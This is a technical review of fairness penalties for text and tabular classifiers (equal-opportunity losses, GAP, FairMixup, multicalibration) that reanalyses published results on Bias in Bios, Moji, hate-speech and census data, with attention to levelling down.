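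Penalising differences in error is especially useful when there are many labels. Suppose a classifier predicts from biographies whether each person is a nurse or a surgeon. In an invented set of 100 biographies, 40 of the 50 women and 10 of the 50 men are nurses, so even a perfect classifier has a ΔDP of 0.60, and a ΔDP penalty conflicts with accuracy. With 28 occupations, the same conflict arises for every occupation that men and women enter at different rates. Such a task also has no natural "positive" label. An error penalty can treat each occupation in turn as the positive label and compare the classifier's errors on the women and men in that occupation.

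### Two loss penalties on a hundred biographies

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, proposed two versions. Write L for the average loss over all examples, L(y) for the average over examples with label y, and L(y,a) for the average over those that also belong to group a. The class-wise version minimises

L + λ × Σ |L(y,a) − L(y)|,

where the sum runs over every combination of label and group. The global version compares each combination with the overall average:

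L + λ × Σ |L(y,a) − L|.

With two groups, L(y) lies between the groups' losses, so the class-wise sum for each label is the difference between those two losses. The global version also penalises a label on which the classifier does unusually badly, or unusually well, for both groups.

The table gives made-up losses for the 100 biographies. Nurses have an average loss of 0.2, surgeons 0.8, and everyone together 0.5.

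| Biographies | Average loss | Share of data | Weight, class-wise (λ = 0.1) | Weight, global (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, women (40) | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Nurses, men (10) | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Surgeons, women (10) | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Surgeons, men (40) | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The class-wise sum is 0.5 for nurses plus 0.5 for surgeons, or 1.0, so the objective is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.60. The global sum is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.4, which makes the objective 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.64.

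The last two columns show the weight each combination gets in training. The class-wise penalty adds λ to the weight of the worse-served group within each label and subtracts λ from the other. It therefore at least halves the gap in weight between male and female surgeons, even though both have high losses. The global penalty raises the weight of both male and female surgeons.

If λ exceeds a combination's share of the data, the class-wise weight turns negative, and training lowers its objective by making more errors on that combination until the two groups' losses are equal. This effect, called levelling down, begins at λ = 0.4 in the example. With 28 occupations and two genders there are 56 combinations with an average share of 1.8%, so a λ of 0.02 is enough to cause it in many of them.

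Shen and colleagues argue that equalising groups' average losses on a label roughly equalises the share of each group the classifier recognises, because the average loss approximates the negative logarithm of that share. The approximation can fail. If two female surgeons both score 0.6 for "surgeon" and two male surgeons score 0.9 and 0.4, the average loss is 0.51 for each pair, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9 × 0.4. The penalty is then zero, even though the classifier recognises both women and only one of the men.

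### Bias in Bios and Moji

Shen and colleagues tested the penalties on two standard datasets. **Bias in Bios**, which Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019, contains short online biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender. The version used here has 257,000 training and 99,000 test biographies. **Moji** contains English tweets that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues collected in 2016. The task is to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad, based on an emoji that the researchers removed from the text. Tweets are grouped by whether they resemble African American English or Standard American English. Dialect serves as a proxy for race, so the group label describes the tweet's language, not how its writer identifies.

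Moji's mix of dialect and sentiment is artificial. In the 100,000 training tweets, 80% of those in African American English are happy and 80% of those in Standard American English are sad. The 8,000 test tweets contain equal numbers of all four combinations. A classifier that used only dialect to predict sentiment would be right about 80% of the training tweets and 50% of the test tweets.

For both tasks, the researchers froze a language model and trained a small network on its embeddings. They used BERT for the biographies and DeepMoji, a model trained on 1.2 billion tweets, for the sentiment task. The gap in the table below is the root mean square of the DEO across labels, so large gaps in a few occupations count heavily. Macro F1 averages the F1 score over occupations and gives rare ones as much weight as common ones. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over ten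 runs.

| Training | Moji accuracy | Moji gap | Bios accuracy | Bios macro F1 | Bios gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 72.1 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 76.0 | 16.7 |
| Class-wise penalty | 75.0 | 10.8 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 12.8 |
| Global penalty | 75.2 | 11.5 | 81.7 | 75.1 | 12.7 |
| Downsampling | 76.2 | 15.0 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 9.2 |
| Reweighting | 76.2 | 14.7 | 76.2 | 69.2 | 8.6 |
| FairBatch | 75.8 | 15.4 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 10.8 |

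Downsampling drops examples of the larger group within each label, and reweighting gives more weight to rarer combinations of group and label. During training, FairBatch adjusts how often it samples each combination.

### Why accuracy rose on Moji

On Moji, both penalties closed nearly three quarters of the gap and raised accuracy by about three points. Shen and colleagues suggest that fairness methods regularise the network, which stops it from relying on dialect. But the test set was built to reward classifiers that don't rely on dialect. On tweets with the training mix, accuracy would be the test accuracy plus 0.3 times the gap, if the gap is the same for both sentiments. That gives about 84% without a penalty, 78% with the class-wise penalty and 81% with reweighting, so the class-wise penalty would lower accuracy by six points instead of raising it by three. Which figure matters depends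 on whether dialect and sentiment are linked in the tweets a developer expects, or only in this dataset because of how it was assembled.

Bias in Bios is the better test of cost because its test set was not balanced. There the penalties closed about 23% of the gap. The class-wise version lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and macro F1 by 3.9, so most of the loss was in rare occupations. The global version lowered macro F1 by only 0.8. Accuracy fell so little partly because the researchers looked for a smaller gap only among settings that kept accuracy close to the best achievable.

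Downsampling and reweighting closed about twice as much of the gap but lowered accuracy by 3.7 and 6.0 points. FairBatch did better than the class-wise penalty on all three measures. It lost this advantage on small training sets when Shen and colleagues kept only the eight most common occupations, which suggests that rare combinations make the penalties less effective. A batch of 1,000 biographies would contain 18 per combination on average, and far fewer for the rare ones.

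A further experiment split the class-wise penalty in two. On Bias in Bios, the half that only raises the weight of the worse-served group reduced the gap to 9.0 points, the same as downsampling, and its accuracy of 80.0% was 1.5 points higher. The half that only lowers the weight of the better-served group widened the gap to 19.2 points and cut macro F1 to 53.2%, as expected if many weights had turned negative. On Moji, where each combination has at least 10% of the training data, the full penalty produced a smaller gap than either half.

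### The fairlib rerun

Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated both tests in *fairlib*, a software library with 14 fairness methods, using a more systematic search for settings. They report fairness as 100 minus the gap, so their scores are converted back to gaps here.

| Training | Moji accuracy | Moji gap | Bios accuracy | Bios gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 72.3 | 38.8 | 82.3 | 14.9 |
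| Class-wise penalty | 75.3 | 10.8 | 81.8 | 11.1 |
| Balanced training | 75.4 | 12.3 | 83.8 | 9.5 |

The penalty's results barely changed, but balanced training raised accuracy on Bias in Bios by 1.6 points, whereas both balancing methods in the earlier paper had lowered it. The method comes from *Balancing out Bias* (2021), which extends equal opportunity to many labels by measuring the catch rate for each label against all the rest. Shen and colleagues had blamed the earlier losses on downsampling, which discards many biographies, and on reweighting, which ignores how hard each occupation is to predict. Neither paper isolates the cause of the reversal, but the reversal means that the apparent advantage of penalties over balancing on this dataset depended on how the researchers did the balancing. Resampling had similarly unpredictable effects on the Jigsaw comments.

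### Average-score penalties return to Bias in Bios

More recent work on text has gone back to penalties that ignore the true label. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, train a second network to predict the group, and they penalise statistical dependence between its hidden layer and the classifier's. They measure dependence with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one probability distribution into another. They prove that this measure, applied to predictions and groups, is proportional to a weighted sum of the demographic parity gaps for all labels. Applied within each true label, it gives the equal-opportunity gap instead. Because their training penalty ignores true labels, it can conflict with accuracy as a ΔDP penalty does. However, the second network can learn from a different dataset, so the biographies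 need no gender labels.

*FairNVT* (2026) also penalises the difference in average scores between men and women, summed over every occupation. It attaches two small trainable modules to a frozen BERT, one for occupation and one for gender, and adds random noise to the gender module's output. On Bias in Bios, it had an accuracy of 80.6% and a demographic parity gap of 1.6 points, compared with 72.8% and 2.0 for the unpenalised classifier. ConGater, an earlier method, had 82.4% and 1.9.

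These figures do not show that a ΔDP penalty improves accuracy. The method changes the network as well as the penalty, and its unpenalised baseline is more than nine points below the one that Shen and colleagues obtained from a frozen BERT. The extra trainable modules may account for most of the gain. The gap of 1.6 points is a demographic parity gap, so it can't be compared with the 2022 gaps of 9 to 13 points, which combine the DEO of each occupation.

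### The group accuracy parity loss

Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, penalise the difference in total error between two groups, without separating the labels. They call their penalty group accuracy parity and abbreviate it GAP, though it is distinct from gap regularisation. The penalty is

(weighted loss for group 1 − weighted loss for group 0)²,

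where the weights make toxic and harmless examples count equally despite their different numbers. Because it pools the labels, missed toxic posts in one group can offset wrongly flagged harmless posts in the other. The class-wise penalty would count both differences.

They tested it with a frozen BERT on 24,783 tweets, grouped by inferred dialect, and on Civil Comments, grouped by whether they mention men or women. Without a penalty, overall accuracy was 88.8% on the tweets, with a difference of 5.9 points between dialects, and 84.7% on the comments, with a difference of 3.9 points between groups. The GAP loss and the class-wise penalty lowered overall accuracy by amounts whose difference could be due to chance. GAP left a smaller accuracy difference between groups than the class-wise penalty did, by 0.9 points on the tweets and 1.5 on the comments. An adversarial method designed to equalise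 false-positive rates lost the most accuracy.

The comparison favours GAP because GAP was designed to reduce accuracy difference, the measure being compared, whereas the class-wise penalty targets errors within each label. Gupta and colleagues describe their loss as corresponding one-to-one with accuracy difference, but groups with equal losses can still differ in accuracy, as in the example of the four surgeons.

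Equal accuracy is also a questionable goal for the tweets. Gupta and colleagues report that annotators labelled 8,725 of the 9,027 tweets in African American English, or 97%, as toxic. The unpenalised classifier was 84.5% accurate on this group, so it made about 1,400 errors. Only 302 of the tweets were labelled harmless, so more than three quarters of the errors must be toxic tweets that it missed. A filter could therefore raise its accuracy on this group by flagging more of its tweets, although the usual complaint is that filters already flag too many of them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the labels themselves may be biased against the dialect.

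### One network for every trade-off

To draw trade-off curves, Gupta and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the set of weights for another network. It minimises

α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × fairness loss

for all values of α between 0 and 1 at once, so a site can compare the resulting classifiers and choose one without retraining. As α fell, both the accuracy difference and overall accuracy fell. With the adversarial method the two fell by similar amounts. With GAP and the class-wise penalty, overall accuracy stayed fairly steady, and GAP closed much more of the difference.

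*Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) applied an earlier form of the loss to the same tweets, using three kinds of network.

| Network | Accuracy, α = 1 | Difference, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 0 | Difference, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.0 | 6.1 | 91.5 | 0.1 |
| Convolutional | 90.0 | 5.9 | 87.4 | 0.4 |
| BiLSTM | 89.5 | 5.8 | 87.3 | 0.3 |

All three nearly eliminated the difference, but the convolutional network lost five times as much accuracy as BERT in doing so.

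### Which group is a post about?

*Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) extends the loss to more than two groups by summing the squared differences for every pair. The task is to detect which groups a post is about, whether or not it is toxic, so the results do not directly measure how toxicity filters perform. The table shows the balanced accuracy of a classifier built on a frozen DistilBERT. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has seven groups and HateXplain has five.

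| Data and training | Average over groups | Best minus worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech, unpenalised | 77.3 | 21.9 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, class-wise penalty | 80.5 | 11.4 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, GAP | 82.0 | 5.5 |
| HateXplain, unpenalised | 74.7 | 11.0 |
| HateXplain, class-wise penalty | 74.8 | 7.3 |
| HateXplain, GAP | 74.7 | 5.2 |

GAP reduced the spread between group scores on both datasets without lowering the average. On Measuring Hate Speech, most of the narrowing came from the lowest group score, which rose by 13.3 points, while the highest fell by 3.1. Detection of posts about Native Americans, one of the rarest groups, improved from 65.0% to 79.0%. On HateXplain, the lowest score rose by only 1.5 points and the highest fell by 4.3, so about three quarters of the narrowing came from the drop in the highest score. The class-wise penalty raised the share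 of wrong labels on Measuring Hate Speech from 7.7% to 12.1%, an increase that balanced accuracy does not show. GAP reduced the share to 6.9%.

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease argue against equalized odds for this task. They state that it can coexist with equal accuracy only if base rates are equal or the classifier guesses at random. In their example, the classifier catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 10%, accuracy is 75% and 71%. In general, when both groups have the same error rates,

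difference in accuracy = difference in base rates × (accuracy on positives − accuracy on negatives).

The difference is therefore also zero for any classifier that is equally accurate on positives and negatives, including a perfect one. The conflict doesn't arise with balanced accuracy, the measure they report, because groups with equal error rates always have equal balanced accuracy.

### Whether error penalties cost less

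When base rates differ, an error penalty has the advantage of avoiding the floor that ΔDP sets on total error. It is still uncertain whether this saves accuracy in practice, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of penalty on the same classifier. The closest comparisons come from the earlier toxicity experiments, which used average scores within each label rather than losses, and their results are mixed. The two kinds of penalty lowered accuracy about equally on the Oxford comments about Black and Asian people, but on comments mentioning Muslims, the ΔEO penalty lowered it less relative to the gap it closed in three of four comparisons.

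Penalties that depend on the true label may also be less stable in training. *FairNVT* uses a ΔDP penalty partly because of this expected instability, and the trouble that rare occupations caused on Bias in Bios is consistent with it.

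## FairMixup with many overlapping groups: hate speech and patient texts

FairMixup interpolates between two groups, but every writer belongs to several, such as a gender, a race and an age group. Closing the gap on each attribute separately can leave gaps between combinations of attributes. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, call these combinations intersectional groups. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 40% of the harmless posts by Black women and by white men, but 20% of those by Black men and by white women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 30% for women, men, Black people and white people, yet the filter flags harmless posts by Black women twice as often as those by Black men.

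In *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024) ran FairMixup on three text datasets with many overlapping groups.

### Tweets and patient responses

Twitter Hate Speech is the English part of Huang and colleagues' corpus; the *OxonFair* comparison used the corpus's Polish tweets. Each tweet has labels for its author's age, race, gender and country, each reduced to two values, giving 2⁴ = 16 combinations. There are 22,818 tweets for training, 4,512 for validation and 5,032 for testing. The smallest group has about 300 tweets and the largest more than 6,000, according to Maheshwari's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Mitigating Allocation Unfairness Across the Machine Learning Pipeline* (2024), which includes the same experiments.

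Numeracy and Anxiety are two tasks that use the same 8,502 free-text responses. In the first, the classifier predicts how well a person understands numbers, and in the second, how anxious they are. Maheshwari and colleagues describe the labels as physicians' scores, which they reduced to two classes. They held out a fifth of the responses, about 1,700, for testing.

For all three tasks, the researchers froze BERT and trained a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units on its embeddings. They also used equal sampling, which draws the same number of training examples from every group. They tuned that number between 100 and 5,000. At 5,000, each tweet from a group of 300 appears about 17 times. The unpenalised classifier also used equal sampling, so the baseline for FairMixup was already rebalanced.

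### From one path to many

The papers don't specify how the researchers extended FairMixup beyond two groups. With sixteen groups, they could have averaged the penalty over all 120 pairs, picked one pair at random for each batch, or compared each group with everyone else. *MultiFair* (Park, 2025), a set of seminar slides about a method for images, notes that earlier mixup-based fairness methods assume a single attribute with two values. MultiFair instead blends examples from all the subgroups together.

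More groups also make the penalty noisier. A batch of 200, the size Chuang and Mroueh used for comments, would hold only about 12 examples from each of 16 groups. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two group averages then has a standard error of 0.12, almost three times as large as with two groups.

Maheshwari and colleagues describe FairMixup as forcing similar predictions on blends of examples from different groups. They don't mention the true label, so this sounds like the ΔDP version of the penalty, although they measured fairness by false positive rates. They tried seven penalty weights, from 0.25 to 100.

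### Two fairness scores, one of them misleading

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative examples, such as harmless tweets, that the classifier labels positive. The best-served group has the lowest rate, and the worst-served group has the highest. These may be different groups for different classifiers.

**Differential fairness (DF)** compares the shares of negative examples that the classifier gets right in these two groups:

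DF = ln[(1 − lowest rate)/(1 − highest rate)].

It is zero when all groups have the same rate. With rates of 18% and 46%, DF = ln(0.82/0.54) = 0.42.

The other score, **IF₀.₅**, is meant to take account of how well the worst-served group does as well as of the gap:

IF₀.₅ = ½ × highest rate + ½ × (lowest rate/highest rate).

The researchers treat a lower IF₀.₅ as fairer. But the ratio in the second half of the formula reaches its maximum of 1 when the groups are equal, so equality makes the score worse. A classifier with a false positive rate of 10% in every group would score 0.55, which is worse than the 0.43 for one with rates from 18% to 46%. The published scores are consistent with this formula. The researchers also used IF₀.₅ to choose each method's settings, so they may have passed over a penalty weight that brought the groups closer together. The rates themselves and DF are better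 evidence of fairness.

### FairMixup and its rivals

The table includes unpenalised training, the researchers' own augmentation method, adversarial debiasing and FairGrad. FairGrad adjusts each group's weight during training according to how fairly the classifier currently treats that group. Balanced accuracy and the false positive rates are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Data and training | Balanced accuracy | Rate, best-served | Rate, worst-served | DF | IF₀.₅ |
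|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Twitter Hate Speech** | | | | | |
| Unpenalised | 81 | 18 | 46 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| FairMixup | 81 | 18 | 46 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial | 79 | 18 | 48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| FairGrad | 80 | 17 | 49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Augmentation | 81 | 6 | 36 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| **Numeracy** | | | | | |
| Unpenalised | 70 | 21 | 46 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| FairMixup | 69 | 21 | 45 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial | 69 | 15 | 39 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
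| FairGrad | 70 | 19 | 45 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Augmentation | 69 | 14 | 39 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| **Anxiety** | | | | | |
| Unpenalised | 63 | 25 | 51 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| FairMixup | 61 | 28 | 55 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial | 63 | 27 | 55 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| FairGrad | 63 | 29 | 56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Augmentation | 60 | 13 | 35 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

FairMixup made no visible difference on the tweets. On Numeracy, it lowered the worst-served group's rate by one point, far less than the standard deviation of five or six points between runs. On Anxiety, both rates rose and balanced accuracy fell by two points.

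The researchers also tested a penalty on DF itself, a method similar to gap regularisation. It raised DF on all three datasets. The increase was largest on Numeracy, where DF rose from 0.38 to 0.60 and the worst-served group's rate rose from 46% to 61%. This may be partly because the penalty was originally designed for demographic parity.

Small group sizes inflate all of these measured gaps. Suppose the 1,700 test responses fall into eight equal groups and half are truly negative, so each group has about 106 negative responses. If every group had the same underlying false positive rate of 38%, each measured rate would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, and the highest and lowest of the eight would typically differ by 13 points by chance alone, compared with the unpenalised gap of 26 points on Anxiety. Averaging over five training runs doesn't remove this error if all five use the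 same test responses.

### Levelling down in numbers

A smaller gap can come with worse results for every group. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares two classifiers. One catches 65% of positive examples in the worst-served group and 95% in the best-served, while the other catches 50% and 60%. The second does worse for both groups but counts as fairer on both measures, with a gap of 10 points instead of 30 and a DF of 0.18 instead of 0.38. In the purest case of levelling down, the best-served group's rate would fall from 95% to 65% and the worst-served group's would stay at 65%.

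Training often moves in this direction because it closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain that a classifier loses the least accuracy by changing its least confident decisions. These occur in both groups, and changing them helps the worse-served group but harms the better-served one. Closing the whole gap by helping the worse-served group would mean overturning more confident decisions and losing more accuracy. When a paper reports only the difference between groups, readers can't tell whether it shrank because one group was helped or because the other was harmed.

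With many groups, overall accuracy can also hide a large drop in accuracy for the best-served or worst-served group, because most examples belong to neither.

Maheshwari and colleagues count a method as levelling down if either the best-served or the worst-served group does worse than under unpenalised training. By that test, FairMixup levelled down on Anxiety. It didn't help the worst-served group there, and the gap between the two groups widened from 26 to 27 points.

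### The 2023 results for FairMixup

*Fair Without Leveling Down* also includes FairMixup, on the same three text datasets and the same kind of network. The researchers chose settings by DF, so these results don't depend on the misleading IF₀.₅ score. They also measured catch rates. In each cell below, the first percentage is for unpenalised training and the second is for FairMixup.

| Data and measure | Balanced accuracy | Best-served | Worst-served |
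|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, false positives | 81 → 81 | 18 → 18 | 47 → 49 |
| Numeracy, false positives | 70 → 70 | 22 → 22 | 50 → 48 |
| Anxiety, false positives | 63 → 61 | 27 → 30 | 50 → 61 |
| Twitter, catch rate | 79 → 76 | 96 → 98 | 77 → 84 |
| Numeracy, catch rate | 68 → 70 | 87 → 81 | 61 → 54 |
| Anxiety, catch rate | 63 → 62 | 77 → 75 | 47 → 45 |

The two papers agree on false positives. FairMixup changed little on the tweets and Numeracy but did harm on Anxiety. The harm was greater in the 2023 paper, where the worst-served group's rate rose by 11 points, more than the standard deviations of 3 and 7 points. DF on Anxiety was 0.58 in 2023 and 0.47 in 2024, even though the researchers chose the 2023 settings to make DF small. A gap measured on a few small validation groups seems to be a poor guide to the gap on new responses.

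FairMixup's one clear gain was in the catch rate for hate speech, which rose by 7 points in the worst-served group and 2 in the best-served, so the gap narrowed without levelling down. However, balanced accuracy fell by 3 points, so the false positive rate must have risen more than the catch rate did. If the overall catch rate rose by 2 to 7 points, the false positive rate rose by 8 to 13. Much of the gain may therefore have come from flagging more tweets of every kind, which a lower threshold would also do. On Numeracy, FairMixup lowered the catch rate in both the best-served and worst-served groups, and the gap did not close.

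Maheshwari and colleagues also added attributes one at a time and tracked results for the worst-served group. The fairness methods generally matched or beat unpenalised training with one or two attributes, but their advantage mostly disappeared with three or more. For catch rates on Numeracy, FairGrad and adversarial debiasing were well ahead of unpenalised training with one attribute but behind it with three.

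The researchers attribute the decline to the shrinking number of examples per group. That explains why the methods stopped helping, but part of the worst-served group's decline comes from splitting the groups. A broad group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so splitting it can only make the worst rate worse or leave it unchanged. FairMixup also performed poorly on tabular data with up to 81 groups, which the next section covers.

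### Blending examples without a penalty

The augmentation method in the 2024 paper also blends embeddings, but it uses the blends as extra training examples and adds no penalty. To make a new example for African American men under 45, the program takes three examples with the same true label, one from each of three broader groups: African American men, men under 45, and African Americans under 45. If the label is positive, the program adds up their embeddings using a learned weight for each broader group. If it is negative, the program instead learns a weight for each number in the embedding. It chooses the weights to make the new examples resemble real ones from the target group and the broader groups, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy. An ordinary classifier then trains on both the real and artificial examples.

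This method had the lowest false positive rates in the table on Anxiety, and on the tweets it cut the worst-served group's rate from 46% to 36% without lowering balanced accuracy. But if false positives on the tweets fell by 10 to 12 points overall while balanced accuracy stayed the same, the catch rate must have fallen by about as much. The same calculation implies that the catch rate on Anxiety fell by roughly 18 to 22 points. The paper gives no catch rates for this method, so the classifier may simply have labelled fewer examples positive. In the thesis, Maheshwari reports a much weaker result for the tweets, with a rate of 44% rather than 36% for the worst-served group. The figures for the other methods are the same in the paper and the thesis.

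The researchers' check casts doubt on how much the choice of broader groups matters. They made new examples for each group from broader groups that contain none of its members. Examples for European American men under 45, for instance, came from African American women, women over 45, and African Americans over 45. On the tweets, IF₀.₅ was 0.29 with these examples and 0.27 with the original method, compared with 0.46 for unpenalised training. On photographs of faces, the original method did better than this variant as the number of attributes grew.

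### Is equality worth having if it helps nobody?

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down is rarely justified in machine learning. Their example is a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. Once developers have improved detection for Black patients as far as they can, they could close the remaining gap only by missing more cancers among white patients, which harms those patients and helps nobody. They add that withdrawing a benefit instead of extending it can express contempt for the people who asked for it, as when Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. They want developers to set a minimum level of performance for every group and raise the groups below it. Strict egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself, so it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, even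 if the inequality has no further bad effects. On this view, levelling down makes the outcome better in one respect even though it benefits no one, and most egalitarians would weigh that gain against the loss of welfare. Kuppler and colleagues, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues quote as opponents, apply the idea to classifiers and see "no obvious reason" why some people should deserve more prediction errors than others. Levelling down can also be defended by what it achieves later. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered same-sex marriage, and many gay and lesbian residents took this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that case because the county meant the measure to be temporary and to end in wider access.

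## Which part of FairMixup does the work: tests on census data and faces

The tests that come closest to separating the effects of FairMixup's parts used census records and photographs of faces. They still matter for text classifiers because the experiments on comments, tweets and patient responses ran the whole method at once, so any gain or loss there could have come from the penalty, the blended examples or the way the program filled its batches.

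Halevy and colleagues tested FairMixup's three parts, balancing, blending and a penalty, in different combinations. Balancing draws half of each batch from the group of interest and half from everyone else, however small the group is. Blending pairs a member of the group with a non-member and takes a weighted average of the two. The penalty then trains the model to reduce the change in average score from one group to the other.

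FairMixup uses blended examples only to calculate the fairness penalty, and the classifier learns the labels from real examples. Ordinary mixup has no fairness penalty and trains the classifier on the blended examples, with labels blended in the same proportions. For instance, a mix of 70% of a positive example and 30% of a negative one gets the label 0.7.

### When FairMixup and gap regularisation are the same

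Write μ(t) for the average score of blends that take a share t from one group and 1 − t from the other. The FairMixup penalty, the total change in average score along the path, is then

R = ∫₀¹ |dμ/dt| dt.

Chuang and Mroueh estimate this integral from one random value of t per batch. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers being blended, μ(t) is a straight line, so R equals ΔDP and the two methods are identical.

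Their Proposition 3 gives the weights for a simplified classifier with a squared version of the penalty:

v = (λD + λ₂I)⁻¹d.

In this formula, d is the label direction, I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix built from the directions in which the average embedding moves along the path. On a straight path, the average moves only along the group direction, g, so D = ggᵀ and the formula gives the same weights as the gap penalty. On a curved path, D also includes other directions, and the classifier has to rely less on all of them. Any advantage of FairMixup's penalty over a gap penalty must therefore come from curves in the path between the groups.

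### Multicalibration

Halevy and colleagues judged fairness by multicalibration, which requires a classifier's scores to match real frequencies within every group. Suppose a classifier that predicts whether people have jobs gives 1,000 people a score of 0.65, and 650 of them are employed. The score is right on average. But if 100 of the 1,000 are disabled and only 45 of those have jobs, the score is 0.20 too high for the disabled people and about 0.02 too low for the other 900, of whom 605 have jobs.

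To measure this on real data, the researchers sort each group's scores into bands 0.1 wide. In each band they compare the average score with the share of people whose true label is positive, and the largest difference is the group's violation. A classifier is multicalibrated to within 0.05 if no group has a violation above 0.05. Groups can overlap, so a disabled Black person can count in the groups for disabled people, Black people and disabled Black people.

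Like ordinary calibration, multicalibration conflicts with a ΔDP of zero when base rates differ.

### Thirteen training methods on eighty tasks

The data came from the American Community Survey, an annual census survey. The two things to predict were whether a person has a job and whether their income is above the state median. Predicting each one for ten states and four years made 80 tasks. The groups were disabled people, racial groups, and the disabled members of each racial group. There were up to 81 groups at a time, and up to 55 of them each made up less than 0.25% of the population.

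The 13 training methods were:

- ordinary training, with no balancing, blending or penalty
- balancing alone
- ordinary mixup
- three versions of balancing with blending, which used the ordinary loss on the blends instead of a fairness penalty
- four versions of FairMixup, with different penalties
- two versions of post-processing, which corrects scores after training
- ordinary mixup followed by post-processing.

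To handle many groups, the researchers built batches around each group in turn and averaged the largest of the groups' penalties. The post-processing needs a quarter of the training data, which the classifier can't then use. It finds a group and score band with a violation above 0.01, shifts those scores by the average error, and repeats until no such violations remain. It then applies the same list of corrections to new people's scores.

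The table shows two of the ten combinations of task and groups, each averaged over 40 datasets. Balanced accuracy is a percentage.

| Training | Income, disabled people: balanced accuracy | Violation | Employment, all groups: balanced accuracy | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.82 | 0.109 | 82.37 | 0.674 |
| Ordinary mixup | 79.67 | 0.099 | 81.64 | 0.628 |
| Balancing alone | 78.93 | 0.133 | 81.96 | 0.705 |
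| Balancing and blending | 78.91 | 0.131 | 81.95 | 0.713 |
| FairMixup (ΔDP) | 78.90 | 0.128 | 81.98 | 0.715 |
| Post-processing | 79.64 | 0.147 | 82.14 | 0.559 |
| Mixup and post-processing | 79.58 | 0.132 | 81.57 | 0.526 |

FairMixup was less accurate than ordinary training and had larger violations in both cases. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy and the rise in violations appeared with balancing alone. Adding blends and then the penalty changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.03 points and the violation by at most 0.008 at each step.

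### What the headline percentages measure

Halevy and colleagues score each result by averaging the percentage rise in balanced accuracy and the percentage fall in the worst group's calibration violation, both relative to ordinary training. By this score, FairMixup did worse than ordinary training in 36 of 40 comparisons, by between 2.2% and 11.9%. Its balanced accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on employment and 1.0 on income, so most of the deterioration was in calibration.

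Ordinary mixup improved the score in nine of ten cases, by between 1.2% and 3.2%. The largest gain, 14.22%, came from mixup with post-processing on the income task, with the larger racial groups. The score can improve even when accuracy falls. In that case, balanced accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.3%, so the worst violation must have fallen by about 29%. On the employment task, mixup alone lowered balanced accuracy by 0.7 points, more than any version of FairMixup did.

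Among the methods that balance their batches, the largest loss, 12.29%, was in predicting income with disabled people as the only group. In the paper's introduction, the researchers attribute losses of up to this size to balancing and the penalty together, but the method that lost 12.29% used only balancing. The four versions of FairMixup lost between 10.1% and 11.9% in the same test. The researchers call the penalty's effect inconclusive.

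They attribute the harm to the classifier seeing too few people from the majority in balanced batches. Repetition may also matter. Disabled people make up 7% of the income data, so filling half of every batch with them makes the network see each of them about seven times as often as in ordinary training. It could then memorise individual people's outcomes and become overconfident about the group. In the employment data, where 15% of people are disabled, balancing for disabled people alone improved the score by 2.1%.

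Balancing also lengthens training when there are many groups, because the program runs a full set of batches for each one. The longer training can't explain the income result for disabled people, because that test had only one group.

The researchers also conclude that FairMixup's benefit comes from training on blended data. The table supports this only for ordinary mixup, which trains on blended labels and doesn't balance its batches. Adding blended data to balanced batches hardly changed the result.

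### Is this a fair test of FairMixup?

FairMixup aims to reduce ΔDP or ΔEO, but the researchers judged it on calibration, so it may have closed its target gaps while worsening a property it never targeted. Two of the four versions partly address this objection with new penalties on differences in average prediction error between a group and everyone else, either overall or within each score band. On income with disabled people as the group, these versions lost 11.9% and 11.3%, slightly more than the ΔDP version. But even these penalties don't fully capture calibration, since they are zero when the scores are equally wrong for both groups.

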